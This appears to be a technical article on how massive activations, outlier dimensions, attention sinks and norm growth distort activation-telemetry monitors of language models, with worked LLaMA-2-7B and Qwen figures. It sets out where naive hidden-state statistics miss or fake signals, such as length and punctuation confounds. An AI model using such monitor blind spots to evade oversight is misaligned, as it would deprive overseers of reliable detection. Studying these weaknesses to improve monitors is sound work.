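# Massive activations, outlier dimensions and residual-norm growth as confounds in activation telemetry

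## The residual stream and the statistics monitors take from it

Activation telemetry is the routine logging of summary statistics from inside a language model while it runs. At every layer, an operator records a few numbers, usually the mean, variance and norm (geometric length) of the model's internal vectors, and watches for unusual values that might accompany unsafe behaviour, such as a deceptive answer or compliance with a request the model should refuse. The model computes these vectors anyway, so logging the statistics adds little computation. It requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only for open-weights models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. The model's architecture and training also shift these statistics, often by a large amount, for reasons that have little to do with the content of the text.

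### How a hidden state comes about

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, works on tokens, such as words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and line breaks. Many models also place a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before the text. An embedding table turns each token into a vector of d numbers, and a stack of layers then revises that vector. Each of the d coordinates is called a dimension (papers also say channel or feature). Llama-2-7B, an open-weights model from Meta, has 4,096 dimensions and 32 layers, so an input of ten tokens gives about 40,000 values per layer.

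Every layer contains two blocks, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe in the order in which they act. First an attention block gathers information from the vectors of the current and earlier tokens. Then a feed-forward block transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

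h(l+1) = h(l) + F(norm(h(l)))

Here h(l) is the vector before the step, F is the block and norm is a rescaling described below. Strictly, each layer performs this step twice, which makes 64 additions in Llama-2-7B. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream. It is only the sum of the token's embedding and every block output so far, so a block's output stays in it unless a later block adds the opposite. The hidden state is the value of the stream after a given layer, for one token or for all tokens of an input.

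The rescaling in most recent open models is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper version of the older LayerNorm:

RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication dimension by dimension, and g is a learned gain with one number per dimension. RMSNorm rescales every vector to length √d, or 64 when d is 4,096, before applying the gain. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the d values before rescaling. A model that normalizes the input to each block is called a pre-norm model.

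It matters for monitoring that a pre-norm model normalizes the input to each block but not the stream itself, to which it adds the block's output. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) gives the identity RMSNorm(αx) = RMSNorm(x) for any positive α. If a hidden state is multiplied by ten, the next block therefore reads the same input and returns the same output, but that output counts for a tenth as much because it is added to a vector ten times as long. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) stresses that the length of the stream has almost no effect on what the block computes, yet determines how far the block's update can turn the vector.

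Vector lengths differ greatly between the stream and its normalized copy. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and recorded vector lengths before and after each normalization. In Llama-2-7B, the vectors entering the normalization had an average length of 44.3 and a standard deviation of 19.6. Those reaching the attention block averaged 26.2, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The gain presumably explains why this average is not 64. An operator who logs the stream therefore records a lot of variation in length that never reaches the blocks, and two teams who log on different sides of the normalization are measuring different quantities.

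Some models rescale the residual stream. The original transformer and BERT normalize it after adding each block's output, then pass on the rescaled vector. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a "depth-scaled residual connection" that divides the stream by the square root of the number of block outputs accumulated in it. Measurements of the stream's size in these models are not comparable with those from models that leave it unscaled, so thresholds do not carry over between the two designs.

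### What the naive log contains

Take one token at one layer, with hidden state x = (x₁, …, x_d). The naive log holds four statistics, all computed over dimensions:

- mean: μ = (x₁ + … + x_d) / d
- variance: σ² = the average of (x_i − μ)²
- root mean square: RMS = the square root of the average of x_i²
- norm: ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + … + x_d²)

They look like four readings and amount to two. Write each x_i as μ + (x_i − μ), square it and add up over the dimensions. The cross term is 2μ times the sum of the deviations from the mean, which is zero, and what remains is

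‖x‖² = d(μ² + σ²)

The root mean square is just the norm divided by √d. Anyone who knows the mean and the variance knows the rest.

Gupta and colleagues describe the mean and standard deviation geometrically. The mean measures how far the vector points along the uniform direction (1, 1, …, 1), and the standard deviation, up to a factor of √d, is the length of what remains after that component is removed. The mean's share of the squared norm is therefore the squared cosine of the angle between the vector and the uniform direction. They found average angles of 89.5 degrees in Llama-2-7B and 90.0 in Llama-3-8B. At 89.5 degrees, the mean accounts for less than one part in ten thousand of the squared norm. GPT-2 XL was the exception at 101.5 degrees, but even there the share is only about 4%. In most of these models, then, any one of variance, root mean square and norm nearly determines the other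 two, so an alarm raised by all three should count as one piece of evidence.

The mean also depends on the choice of basis. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the residual stream, along with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Such a rotation preserves the norm but can change the mean over dimensions, so nothing in the architecture gives that average a meaning. In a trained model, what it measures depends on which dimensions happen to hold large values.

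Suppose a token's activation vector has 4,096 dimensions with typical values around 1, so that its norm is 64 and its variance is about 1. Changing a single dimension to 1,000 moves the mean by only 0.24, but raises the variance to about 245 and the norm to about 1,002. The variance and norm now depend almost entirely on that one dimension, so the other 4,095 could change considerably with little effect on either.

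Logs seldom keep a row for every token. They pool the values instead, most simply by averaging the per-token norms over the input, which makes the result depend on the length of the text. Suppose the token just described comes first and all the others have norm 64. The average norm is 158 for a ten-token input, 73 for 100 tokens and 65 for 1,000. The average falls by 59% from the shortest input to the longest, even though only the number of ordinary tokens has changed. A single variance over all tokens and dimensions also depends on length, because the first token's large value is squared and its weight falls as the text gets longer.

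The operator then compares the pooled figure with figures from the same layer on other inputs, or from other layers on the same input. Any difference between the texts can affect the first comparison, and any change the model makes to the residual stream between layers can affect the second.

### Four artefacts and the axes they distort

A log of hidden states has three axes, token, dimension and layer. Four well-documented artefacts disturb them in different places.

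A massive activation is a very large value at one token and one dimension. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sets the usual criterion, a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median of the hidden state. In LLaMA-2-7B, the largest is about 10,000 times the median. These values stay nearly constant through most of the middle layers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) calls the tokens that carry them spike tokens.

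The criterion is loose, as its proposers say, and it does not transfer well between models. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, note that small models show the same pattern at values below the absolute threshold. They instead use the ratio of the largest value to the median, but warn that this ratio can rise during training while the largest value falls, because the median falls faster. The location does not transfer either. Three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in random seed had no dimension in common among their top three.

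An outlier dimension has unusually large or variable values across many tokens, so it distorts a whole column of the activation matrix. Outlier dimensions are sometimes confused with massive activations, and Sun, Chen and colleagues checked whether the two overlap. They ran 100 sequences through each model and applied an earlier criterion from Dettmers and colleagues. A dimension qualified if, in at least 91 of the sequences, it reached magnitudes above 6.0 in over a quarter of the layers and for over 6% of the tokens. They found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA-2-7B and 25 in LLaMA-2-13B, none of which carried massive activations. The definition of an outlier dimension also varies. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) uses only the last layer and requires extreme values on a majority of inputs.

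A sink token receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning, so it distorts the token axis. The common explanation is that the softmax function forces each token's attention weights to add up to one, so when no earlier token is relevant, the weight collects on tokens with little content, usually the first one. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews this explanation in a survey of the field. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the first-position sink to a two-block subnetwork that needs no semantic content. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that feed-forward blocks in the middle of the network turn other tokens into sinks.

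One formal test in the survey by Su and colleagues counts a token as a sink when the total attention it receives across the input exceeds the average token's total by some factor, for instance 1,000. The attention weights each token assigns sum to one, so the average total received is one, and the most any token can receive equals the number of tokens in the input. No token in an input of 1,000 tokens or fewer can therefore meet a threshold of 1,000, and short prompts need a lower factor.

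Sinks are defined by attention weights, which the naive log does not record. They still show up in the log because sink tokens are often also spike tokens, and *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that the variance of the hidden state is enough to identify the sink. Sinks can also occur without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed the massive activations in models they trained by changing the normalization, and the sinks remained.

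Finally, norm growth is the increase in the stream's length from early to late layers, a distortion along the layer axis. When a block adds u to h, the new squared norm is ‖h‖² + ‖u‖² + 2h·u, so the vector gets longer unless the last term is negative enough to offset ‖u‖². Figliolia and Millidge argue that updates are unlikely to oppose the stream so consistently in a space of thousands of dimensions. If the embedding and all 64 updates have length one, the final norm is about 8 when they are mutually orthogonal and 65 when they all point the same way. Real models can differ from both figures because their updates need not have equal length. Norm growth is also separate from massive activations, which in LLaMA-2-7B appear within a single layer rather than by accumulation.

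### Confounds, and what it costs to remove them

A confound is a cause that changes a monitor's statistic without any change in the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect. Length is one, as the pooled norms above show. Punctuation is another. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that massive activations appear in LLaMA-2-7B at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. An input that contains either mark has four massive activations, and an input with neither has two. A single full stop can therefore shift the pooled variance of a short prompt, as can a chat format that adds markers and line breaks around the user's message.

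Confounds do more harm than noise because more data does not average them out. If the harmful requests in a validation set are one-line commands without a full stop and the harmless ones are ordinary paragraphs, a threshold on the norm might separate the two sets well while detecting only punctuation. It is just as easy to miss a real change. In the ten-token example, a 10% rise in the norm of every ordinary token (one that is neither a spike nor a sink) moves the pooled average by less than 4%, which may go unnoticed.

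A monitor can exclude the artefacts by skipping certain tokens or rescaling certain dimensions, but how much information this loses depends on the artefact. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations of LLaMA-2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 69% to 37%. Accuracy did not change when they instead set these values to their averages over 100 text sequences. The model needs the values, but they act as constants and carry little information about the particular input, so a log can probably omit them with little loss. However, the averages and tests come from ordinary text, and the values may be less constant under an adversarial prompt.

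Discarding the other artefacts looks more harmful. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* traces last-layer outlier dimensions to a mechanism that favours frequent words, and removing a few of these dimensions noticeably hurts prediction. *LayerRoPE* (2026) disputes that norm growth is a defect and interprets it as a learned code for depth. The evidence about sink tokens is more limited. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work reporting that, in models that handle both images and text, the sink holds global information that shapes the output.

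*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* shows by a short induction over layers that, in a pre-norm transformer, the hidden states of all tokens at any one layer fully determine the next-token prediction. Whatever inside the model leads to a deceptive next word is therefore somewhere in those vectors. The proof does not show that it lies in the ordinary tokens and dimensions, so excluding the outliers could remove it.

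## LLaMA-2-7B: how four activations set a layer's mean, variance and norm

In LLaMA-2-7B, only a few values distort a hidden-state log. Sun and colleagues list the four largest magnitudes in one hidden state as 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, against a median of 0.2. All four occur in dimensions 1415 and 2533, out of 4,096, on the first token of the input and the first full stop or line break. The two largest values have opposite signs and average 2,556.8 and −1,507.0 over 100 sequences.

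The list ranks the magnitudes without matching them to tokens. But 2,622 is 1.69 times 1,547, and 802 is 1.68 times 477, which suggests that one token has the larger pair and the other has a scaled-down copy. In the calculations below, the larger pair is on the first token.

Sun and colleagues located the massive activations by running 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens each from RedPajama, an open collection of training text. The values appear in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30, so the first token's norm is nearly the same in 29 of the 32 rows of a layer-by-layer log. What the layers in between do to that token barely changes its norm. If a block adds an update as long as an ordinary token's vector (about 25, on the assumption made below) at a right angle to a vector of length 3,000, the length grows by about 0.1.

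The larger pair of activations depends more on a token's position than on which token it is. Sun and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a BOS token, and when they added one at the start, the massive activations of LLaMA-2-7B stayed at the same positions. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) tested every token in LLaMA's vocabulary at the start of an input, and the vast majority took on a large norm in the intermediate layers. Filtering out special tokens therefore removes none of these activations if the model runs without a BOS token, and splitting a long document into chunks that are processed separately creates a new pair at the start of each chunk. Fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B for chat left the values and positions of its massive activations largely unchanged.

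Dimensions 1415 and 2533 are not among the ten outlier dimensions that the earlier test found in this model. This is partly because the test requires large values at more than 6% of tokens, and these dimensions have them at only two tokens, or 0.05% of a 4,096-token input. In an input of 33 tokens or fewer, two tokens are more than 6%, so both dimensions would pass the test. A team that calibrates on short prompts could easily classify them as outlier dimensions and correct them at every token, even though only two tokens are affected.

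### How the figures change with length

Four values can outweigh a whole layer because the variance and the norm both depend on squares. The squares of these four add up to about 10.14 million. To compare that with the rest of the hidden state, assume that all the other values have a root mean square of 0.4. An ordinary token then has a squared norm of 4,096 × 0.16 = 655 and a norm of 25.6. For an input of T tokens that includes a full stop or line break:

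sum of squares ≈ 10,139,000 + 655 T

layer RMS ≈ √((10,139,000 + 655 T) / (4,096 T))

The 0.4 figure is an assumption, but it roughly matches the published magnitudes. If the ordinary values were normally distributed, a median magnitude of 0.2 would imply a root mean square of about 0.3, and the 1.1 reported for the top 1% would imply about 0.43.

| Tokens in the input | Share of the squared norm in the four values | Layer RMS | Average token norm | Median token norm |
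|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 15.7 | 418 | 25.6 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5.0 | 65 | 25.6 |
| 1,000 | 93.9% | 1.6 | 30 | 25.6 |
| 4,096 | 79.1% | 0.87 | 26.6 | 25.6 |

The layer's root mean square falls by a factor of 18 from the top row to the bottom, although the ordinary tokens are unchanged. The variance over all tokens and dimensions is nearly equal to the square of the root mean square, so it drops from about 248 to 0.76. The four activations would still account for half of the squared norm in a sequence of about 15,500 tokens, nearly four times the length of the test sequences.

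The assumed 0.4 matters very little for short inputs. Gupta and colleagues measured an average vector length of 44.3 in this model, which corresponds to a root mean square of 0.69. With that figure, the share falls to 56% at 4,096 tokens but is still 99.8% at ten tokens. The assumption also leaves out a band of middling values. The tenth-largest magnitude is 45.7 and the hundredth is 10.6, and the squares of the values ranked fifth to hundredth add between 0.4% and 3% to the sum of the four largest squares. That is more than all the ordinary values of a ten-token input add, and counting it would put the top-row share between 97% and 99.5%. If these middling values also sit on the two spike tokens, they are part of the same artefact.

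*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) shows mathematically, without relying on LLaMA-2-7B's particular numbers, that one token with a large enough norm dominates the matrix of all token vectors, even when the other tokens point in unrelated directions. With several such tokens, the matrix behaves as if it had at most that many dimensions. If the pairing above is right, LLaMA-2-7B's two spike tokens point in almost the same direction, so one direction would account for nearly all of the matrix for a short input.

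Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured a similar dilution in a different model, Pythia-160M, which is small and has open weights. They pooled activations over tokens and calculated the share of the variance that lay along the single direction with the most variance, which massive activations tend to dominate. The share was 87.6% in chunks of 128 tokens, 66.6% at 512 and 33.0% at 2,049. If each input contributes a fixed amount of extra variance that its length dilutes, the ratio of this share to the remainder should fall by a factor of four each time the length quadruples. It fell by factors of 3.5 and 4.0. This agreement is closer than one might expect, particularly since the longest inputs were several texts joined together.

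The mean also depends on the massive activations, although their opposite signs partly cancel. At the first token, 2,622 and −1,547 add up to 1,075, which raises the mean over 4,096 dimensions by 0.26. An ordinary token whose values scatter independently around zero would typically have a mean about 0.006 above or below zero. In LLaMA-2-13B, both large values are negative, averaging −1,277.5 and −787.8, and they shift the first token's mean by −0.40. The logged mean therefore differs between the two models largely because training produced different signs for a couple of activations.

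An operator can avoid most of the length effect by taking the median of the token norms instead of the average. In the ten-token input, the average is 16 times the median. If the norm of every ordinary token in that input rises by 10%, the kind of broad change a monitor might be meant to detect, the median rises by 10%, the average by 0.5%, and the layer's root mean square by less than 0.01%. At 4,096 tokens, the same change raises the average by 9.6% but the root mean square by only about 2%. The median works as long as ordinary tokens are in the majority, which with two spike tokens means an input of at least five tokens. However, it would also miss an unsafe signal confined to a handful of tokens.

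Logging after RMSNorm changes the distortion but does not remove it. The first token has a root mean square of about 48, nearly all of it from the two massive activations, and RMSNorm divides every value by that number. An ordinary value of 0.4 shrinks to 0.008, while the massive values become roughly 55 and −33. Sun and colleagues observed that after this division, the model's spike tokens looked like vectors with two non-zero entries, and two quite different tokens, the word "Who" and a line break, became extremely similar. The usual detection criterion also fails, because a normalized vector in this model has length 64 before the learned gain, so no value in it can reach the threshold of 100.

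### What one full stop does

A ten-token input without a full stop or line break has only the first token's pair of massive activations. On the same assumptions, its average token norm is 327 and its layer RMS is 15.0. Appending an ordinary word lowers these figures to 300 and 14.3, while appending a full stop instead gives 383 and 15.0. The average norm is therefore 28% higher, and the RMS 5% higher, with the full stop than with the word. If the larger pair belonged to the full stop, both differences would be bigger.

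Longer inputs dilute this effect too. Changing a comma to a full stop in an otherwise unpunctuated input raises the average norm by 16% at 100 tokens and by 3% at 1,000. A second full stop adds nothing, because only the first one carries massive activations. Correcting for punctuation therefore requires checking whether the input contains at least one full stop or line break, rather than counting full stops.

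Skipping the first token is a common remedy and is enough in some models. In GPT-2, where massive activations appear only on the starting token, Delisle and Tan found that leaving out the first position cut the strongest direction's share of the variance from 96.7% to 3.9%. In LLaMA-2-7B, the smaller pair of massive activations would remain. By the arithmetic above, that pair would still account for 99% of the squared norm of the other nine tokens in a ten-token input, and about 25% of the squared norm of the remaining tokens in a 4,096-token input.

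### Whether near-constant values add variance

Whether massive activations affect a monitor that measures variation instead of size depends on how constant they are and which variance the monitor calculates. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) accepts that they may dominate the norm, but argues that they "contribute little variance" because they stay roughly constant across inputs. Exactly constant values would have zero variance across inputs.

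Sun and colleagues report that the largest activation in LLaMA-2-7B is 2,556.8, with a standard deviation of 141.0 across inputs at a fixed position, and the second largest is −1,507.0, with a standard deviation of 83.0. Each standard deviation is only about 5.5% of the activation's magnitude, but the variances are 19,881 and 6,889. The more ordinary values in the same comparison have standard deviations between 0.3 and 0.6, or variances of 0.09 to 0.36. If all 4,094 remaining dimensions behave like that, their variances add up to about 370 to 1,470. The largest activation's variance would then be at least 13 times that sum, and the two large activations would hold about 95% or more of the total variance.

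That estimate uses a few sampled values to represent thousands of dimensions. Some dimensions at the first token may well vary more, but they would have to vary far more to change the conclusion.

In the 13B model, by contrast, the two massive activations have standard deviations of only 14.6 and 8.0, about 1% of their size. The ordinary values vary slightly more than in the 7B model, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 0.8. By the same calculation, the two massive dimensions account for between 8% and 13% of the variance across inputs. That is a large share for two dimensions out of 5,120, but most of the variance is still in the other dimensions. Guda's claim is therefore roughly right for the 13B model but badly wrong for the 7B model.

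It is also correct, or nearly so, for the measurements it was meant to defend. Guda studied eighteen models, none of them LLaMA-2-7B, and compared hidden states across prompts only at each prompt's final token. That token is usually not a spike token, so the data mostly exclude massive activations, whether or not they are constant. There are exceptions, because some of the narrative prompts are single sentences ending in a full stop, and two of the models, Mistral-7B and Mixtral, belong to families in which Sun and colleagues found massive activations on punctuation.

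Even there, they do not seem to dominate the variance. Guda reports an average participation ratio of about 22 across ten models for the narrative prompts, after removing the direction of the predicted word. The participation ratio estimates how many directions share the variance. If two dimensions held 95% of it, the ratio could not exceed about 2.2.

The other kind of variance pools all the tokens of an input, and it can be large even when a dimension's values are the same in every input. Suppose dimension 1415 were always 2,622 at the first token, 802 at the first full stop, and near zero elsewhere. Its variance across inputs would be zero, but its variance across the tokens of a single 4,096-token input would be about 1,835, nearly three times the total of 655 for the 4,094 ordinary dimensions. In a ten-token input it would be about 635,000. The pooled variance is this large because the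 values at those two tokens, though nearly constant from one text to the next, are far from the values at other tokens in the same text.

Guda's finding that norms vary little also applies only to final tokens. In seven models, the standard deviation of the final token's norm was 2% to 4% of its average. Across the ten tokens of the worked example, the standard deviation of the norm is more than twice the average. An alarm threshold tuned on final tokens would therefore be useless on a log that includes the first token.

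### Setting the values to zero, and to their mean

The variance across inputs in LLaMA-2-7B is large, but it could be irrelevant to what the model does. The interventions described earlier address this question directly. Sun and colleagues recorded perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, on three collections of text, in addition to accuracy on five tests.

| LLaMA-2-7B | Perplexity on WikiText | Perplexity on C4 | Perplexity on PG-19 | Average accuracy |
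|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| Massive activations set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| Massive activations set to their mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |

Setting the four activations to zero reduced LLaMA-2-7B's average accuracy on five tests to slightly below the 40% or so expected from blind guessing. Three of the tests offer two possible answers, and the other two usually offer four. Zeroing four median-sized activations instead caused no loss of performance. LLaMA-2-13B broke down in the same way. Its perplexity on WikiText rose from 4.88 to 5,729, and its accuracy fell from 71.94% to 37.50%.

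Replacing the values with their averages, by contrast, changed accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point. This intervention removes all of their variation across inputs, including the standard deviation of 141 that accounts for most of the variance at the first position. Guda's claim is therefore wrong about variance in LLaMA-2-7B, but the intuition behind it holds, because this very large variation makes almost no difference to how well the model predicts text or answers these questions.

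Attention explains why the model needs the massive activations but hardly uses the variation in their values. From layer 3 onwards, most of the attention in LLaMA-2-7B goes to the two spike tokens. Sun and colleagues isolated these tokens' contribution to the attention block's output and found that it was nearly the same vector at every later token and very similar across texts. In effect, the massive activations let the model add a learned constant to each attention output, which the standard architecture does not directly provide.

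Models trained with such a constant built in give this reading some support. Sun and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-2 on about two billion tokens each. One was standard, one had a learnable sink token in front of every sequence, and one had extra learned vectors in each attention head that could absorb attention without using a token from the text. All three performed equally well, but only the last had no massive activations. Three other ways of building in a constant did not eliminate the massive activations. The experiment covers only a small model, so it is uncertain whether a full-sized LLaMA would respond in the same way.

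A monitor of LLaMA-2-7B can leave out dimensions 1415 and 2533 at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, or replace them with their averages, as long as it changes only its own copy of the hidden state. If the logging code writes a vector with these dimensions zeroed back into the forward pass, it repeats the experiment that reduced the model to guessing.

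## Llama and Qwen: why hidden-state size jumps in an early layer and drops near the end

In LLaMA-2-7B, the massive activations appear in the output of layer 2 and last until layer 30. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced how they arise and disappear in Llama and Qwen models by recording the residual stream and what each block adds to it. One or two early blocks, which they call step-up blocks, add the extreme values. Near the end of the network, one or more "step-down" blocks add values of about the same size with the opposite sign, which returns the hidden state to its normal range.

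A block here is half a layer. Blocks are numbered from 1, and each layer's attention block comes before its feed-forward block, so block 4 of LLaMA-2-7B is the feed-forward block of layer 2. The last column below is derived from the block numbers.

| Model | Blocks | Step-up | Step-down | Layers whose output carries the values before cancellation starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 64 | 4 | 62 | 2–30 |
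| LLaMA-2-13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 | 4–38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 | 4–26 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 | 5–44 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 | 7–34 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80 | 14 | 79 | 7–39 |

Massive activations are present in 78% to 91% of the layers in these models. Llama 3 8B cancels them only in its last block, block 64, so the drop appears only in the final row of that model's log. All the step-up blocks in the table are feed-forward blocks. Several step-down blocks are attention blocks, and in Qwen3-14B the only step-down block is an attention block.

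### Why the middle layers leave the values alone

The residual sum carries the massive activations forward, and the middle blocks hardly change them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that these blocks' contributions to the affected dimensions are typically two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the activations themselves. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that without residual connections, massive activations still emerge in early layers but largely stop propagating.

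Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so the massive values persist unless a later block subtracts them, and no middle block does. Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) propose in *Which the Eye Fears* that this is because the blocks barely read the affected dimensions. In three Llama-type models and Qwen3 1.7B, they scored how weakly each weight matrix responds to a given dimension. A score of 0.5 means the dimension gets an average share of the matrix's squared weights, and a score near 1 means the matrix ignores it. In the layer where the effect was strongest, the massive dimensions typically scored 0.70 to 0.78 for the value matrix, which determines what an attention block copies from a token. The matrices that write back to the stream scored about 0.5.

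Their term for this, "read-blindness", seems too strong. A score of 0.70 to 0.78 means the dimension still gets between 28% and 43% of the average squared weight. Even after normalization, the two massive values of a spike token in LLaMA-2-7B are thousands of times larger than its ordinary values, so the output of a matrix with somewhat smaller weights on those two dimensions would still depend mostly on them. The criterion for a massive dimension was also very loose, since a value only had to exceed five times the median.

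Their training experiments are more informative. They trained a 1.28-billion-parameter Llama whose value matrix was constrained to respond to every direction. The massive activations shrank but did not disappear, and perplexity hardly changed (14.24 against 14.21). Other parts of the model instead became less responsive to the dimensions that carry them. The researchers also report that, during training, the weak response to these dimensions develops before the feed-forward block begins to amplify the activations, and conclude that Sun, Canziani and colleagues overemphasize amplification.

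### The feed-forward block as a quadratic amplifier

A step-up block has to turn an input of fixed length into an output of several thousand, and do so for very few tokens. The feed-forward blocks of Llama and Qwen compute

FFN(x) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x))

where x is the normalized hidden state of one token. The block has several thousand intermediate units, about 11,000 in LLaMA-2-7B. Unit i takes two dot products with the input, g_i · x and u_i · x, passes the first through the gate function SiLU and multiplies the results. W_down then adds up the units to give each output dimension. The function is SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), which is close to z when z is large and positive and close to zero when z is large and negative.

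Sun, Canziani and colleagues ran 1,024 sentences through LLaMA-2-7B and found that, for spike tokens in the step-up and step-down blocks, the gate changed neither the direction nor the length of its input very much. If the gate is treated as the identity, unit i contributes (g_i · x)(u_i · x), and output dimension k becomes

y_k ≈ Σ_i w_ki (g_i · x)(u_i · x) = xᵀ S_k x

The number w_ki is the weight from unit i to dimension k, and S_k is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights. Every term multiplies two values of the input, so the output is a quadratic form. Such a form splits into squared projections onto the eigenvectors of S_k, each multiplied by its eigenvalue. In the dimensions that carry massive activations, one eigenvalue λ_k is orders of magnitude larger than the rest. This is partly because g_i and u_i point almost the same way for the units that matter, which makes the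 product of the two dot products nearly a square. With s as the unit eigenvector that belongs to λ_k, and the learned gain of RMSNorm folded into the weights so that x has length √d,

y_k ≈ λ_k (s · x)² = λ_k · d · cos²θ

where θ is the angle between the input and s. For an input that points in a random direction, cos²θ averages 1/d, and the output is about λ_k. For an input that points exactly along s, the output is d times larger. With d = 4,096, an eigenvalue of only 0.64 would give an ordinary token about 0.64 and a perfectly aligned token about 2,600.

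The affected dimensions share almost the same s, so they rise together, and the ratio between any two of them is the ratio of their eigenvalues for any token. This explains why, in LLaMA-2-7B, the larger pair of massive activations has nearly the same ratio as the smaller pair (1.69 and 1.68). The standard deviations of the two largest values are also the same fraction of their averages, about 5.5%, as expected if both follow the same cos²θ. On this account, the second spike token's values are 31% as large as the first's because its cosine with s is about 55% as large.

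Nearly any token aligns with s when it comes first. In LLaMA-2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 vocabulary tokens become spike tokens at the first position, and in six other Llama and Qwen models the share is also above 98%. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention block applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, and that map turns it towards s. Most exceptions are rare characters whose embeddings barely changed during training. Full stops and line breaks can align with s in the same way because they attend mostly to themselves in several early attention heads.

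The amplifier describes these trained models well, but massive activations do not require this kind of feed-forward block. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained some models with purely linear feed-forward blocks and others with attention blocks alone. Both kinds developed massive activations, though these were smaller and built up over several layers.

### One emergence layer and one gating dimension

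*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern by tracking the norm of the first token. In Qwen3-4B, the norm suddenly grows several hundredfold at layer 7, which the paper calls the massive emergence layer. The layer was the same for maths problems, commonsense questions and open-ended text, and for inputs from about ten tokens to over 1,000. The paper also places the layer at 7 in Qwen3-8B and at 4 in Qwen2.5-7B, which matches the step-up blocks above.

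Shi and colleagues add the role of RMSNorm's learned gain, which the derivation above absorbs into the weights. Up to layer 6, the normalization before the feed-forward block gives the first token's vector about the same length as any other token's. At layer 7 the first token's vector comes out much longer, because its large values sit in dimensions with a high gain. Removing this normalization made the massive activations much smaller but did not eliminate them. Without the same layer's feed-forward block, large values still emerged in the middle layers but faded with depth. They conclude that the feed-forward block produces and sustains the massive activations, while the normalization sets their scale.

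Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrow the trigger further, to a single dimension of the feed-forward block's input. They fed LLaMA-3.2-1B sequences of five random tokens. In one example, the first token had a value of 8.8 in dimension 894 after normalization, and none of its other values reached 2 in magnitude. The other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in that dimension. The researchers then gave the block inputs made of random numbers, with the largest number moved to a chosen dimension. Massive activations appeared when that dimension was 894, but not when it was 0 or 1742.

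They repeated the analysis on five other models. The table numbers dimensions from 0, as they do, but layers from 1, whereas they start at 0. The last column compares the gate's input and output at the first token, and would be 1 if the gate left its input unchanged.

| Model | Layer | Gating dimension | Sign that triggers | Cosine across the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | 894 | positive | 0.86 |
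| LLaMA-2-7B | 2 | 310 | positive | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 1395 | negative | 0.23 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626 | negative | 0.30 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3 | 2 | negative | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 717 | positive | 0.92 |

The gate is therefore close to the identity in LLaMA-2-7B, where Sun, Canziani and colleagues derived their result, but far from it in the two Qwen-based models. Mao and colleagues prove that the output is still quadratic without assuming a near-identity gate. As the value v in the gating dimension grows, SiLU leaves some units almost unchanged and reduces the others to nearly zero. The output then approaches v² times a fixed vector, to which only the unchanged units contribute. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, a single unit contributes almost all of this vector, so the pattern of massive activations is essentially a scaled-up column of W_down.

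One of their experiments shows why the gate matters. They overwrote the first token's gating value in LLaMA-3.2-1B, and the massive activations appeared when it was set to +25 but not when it was set to −25. A purely quadratic form would give almost the same output for both values, because squaring removes the sign.

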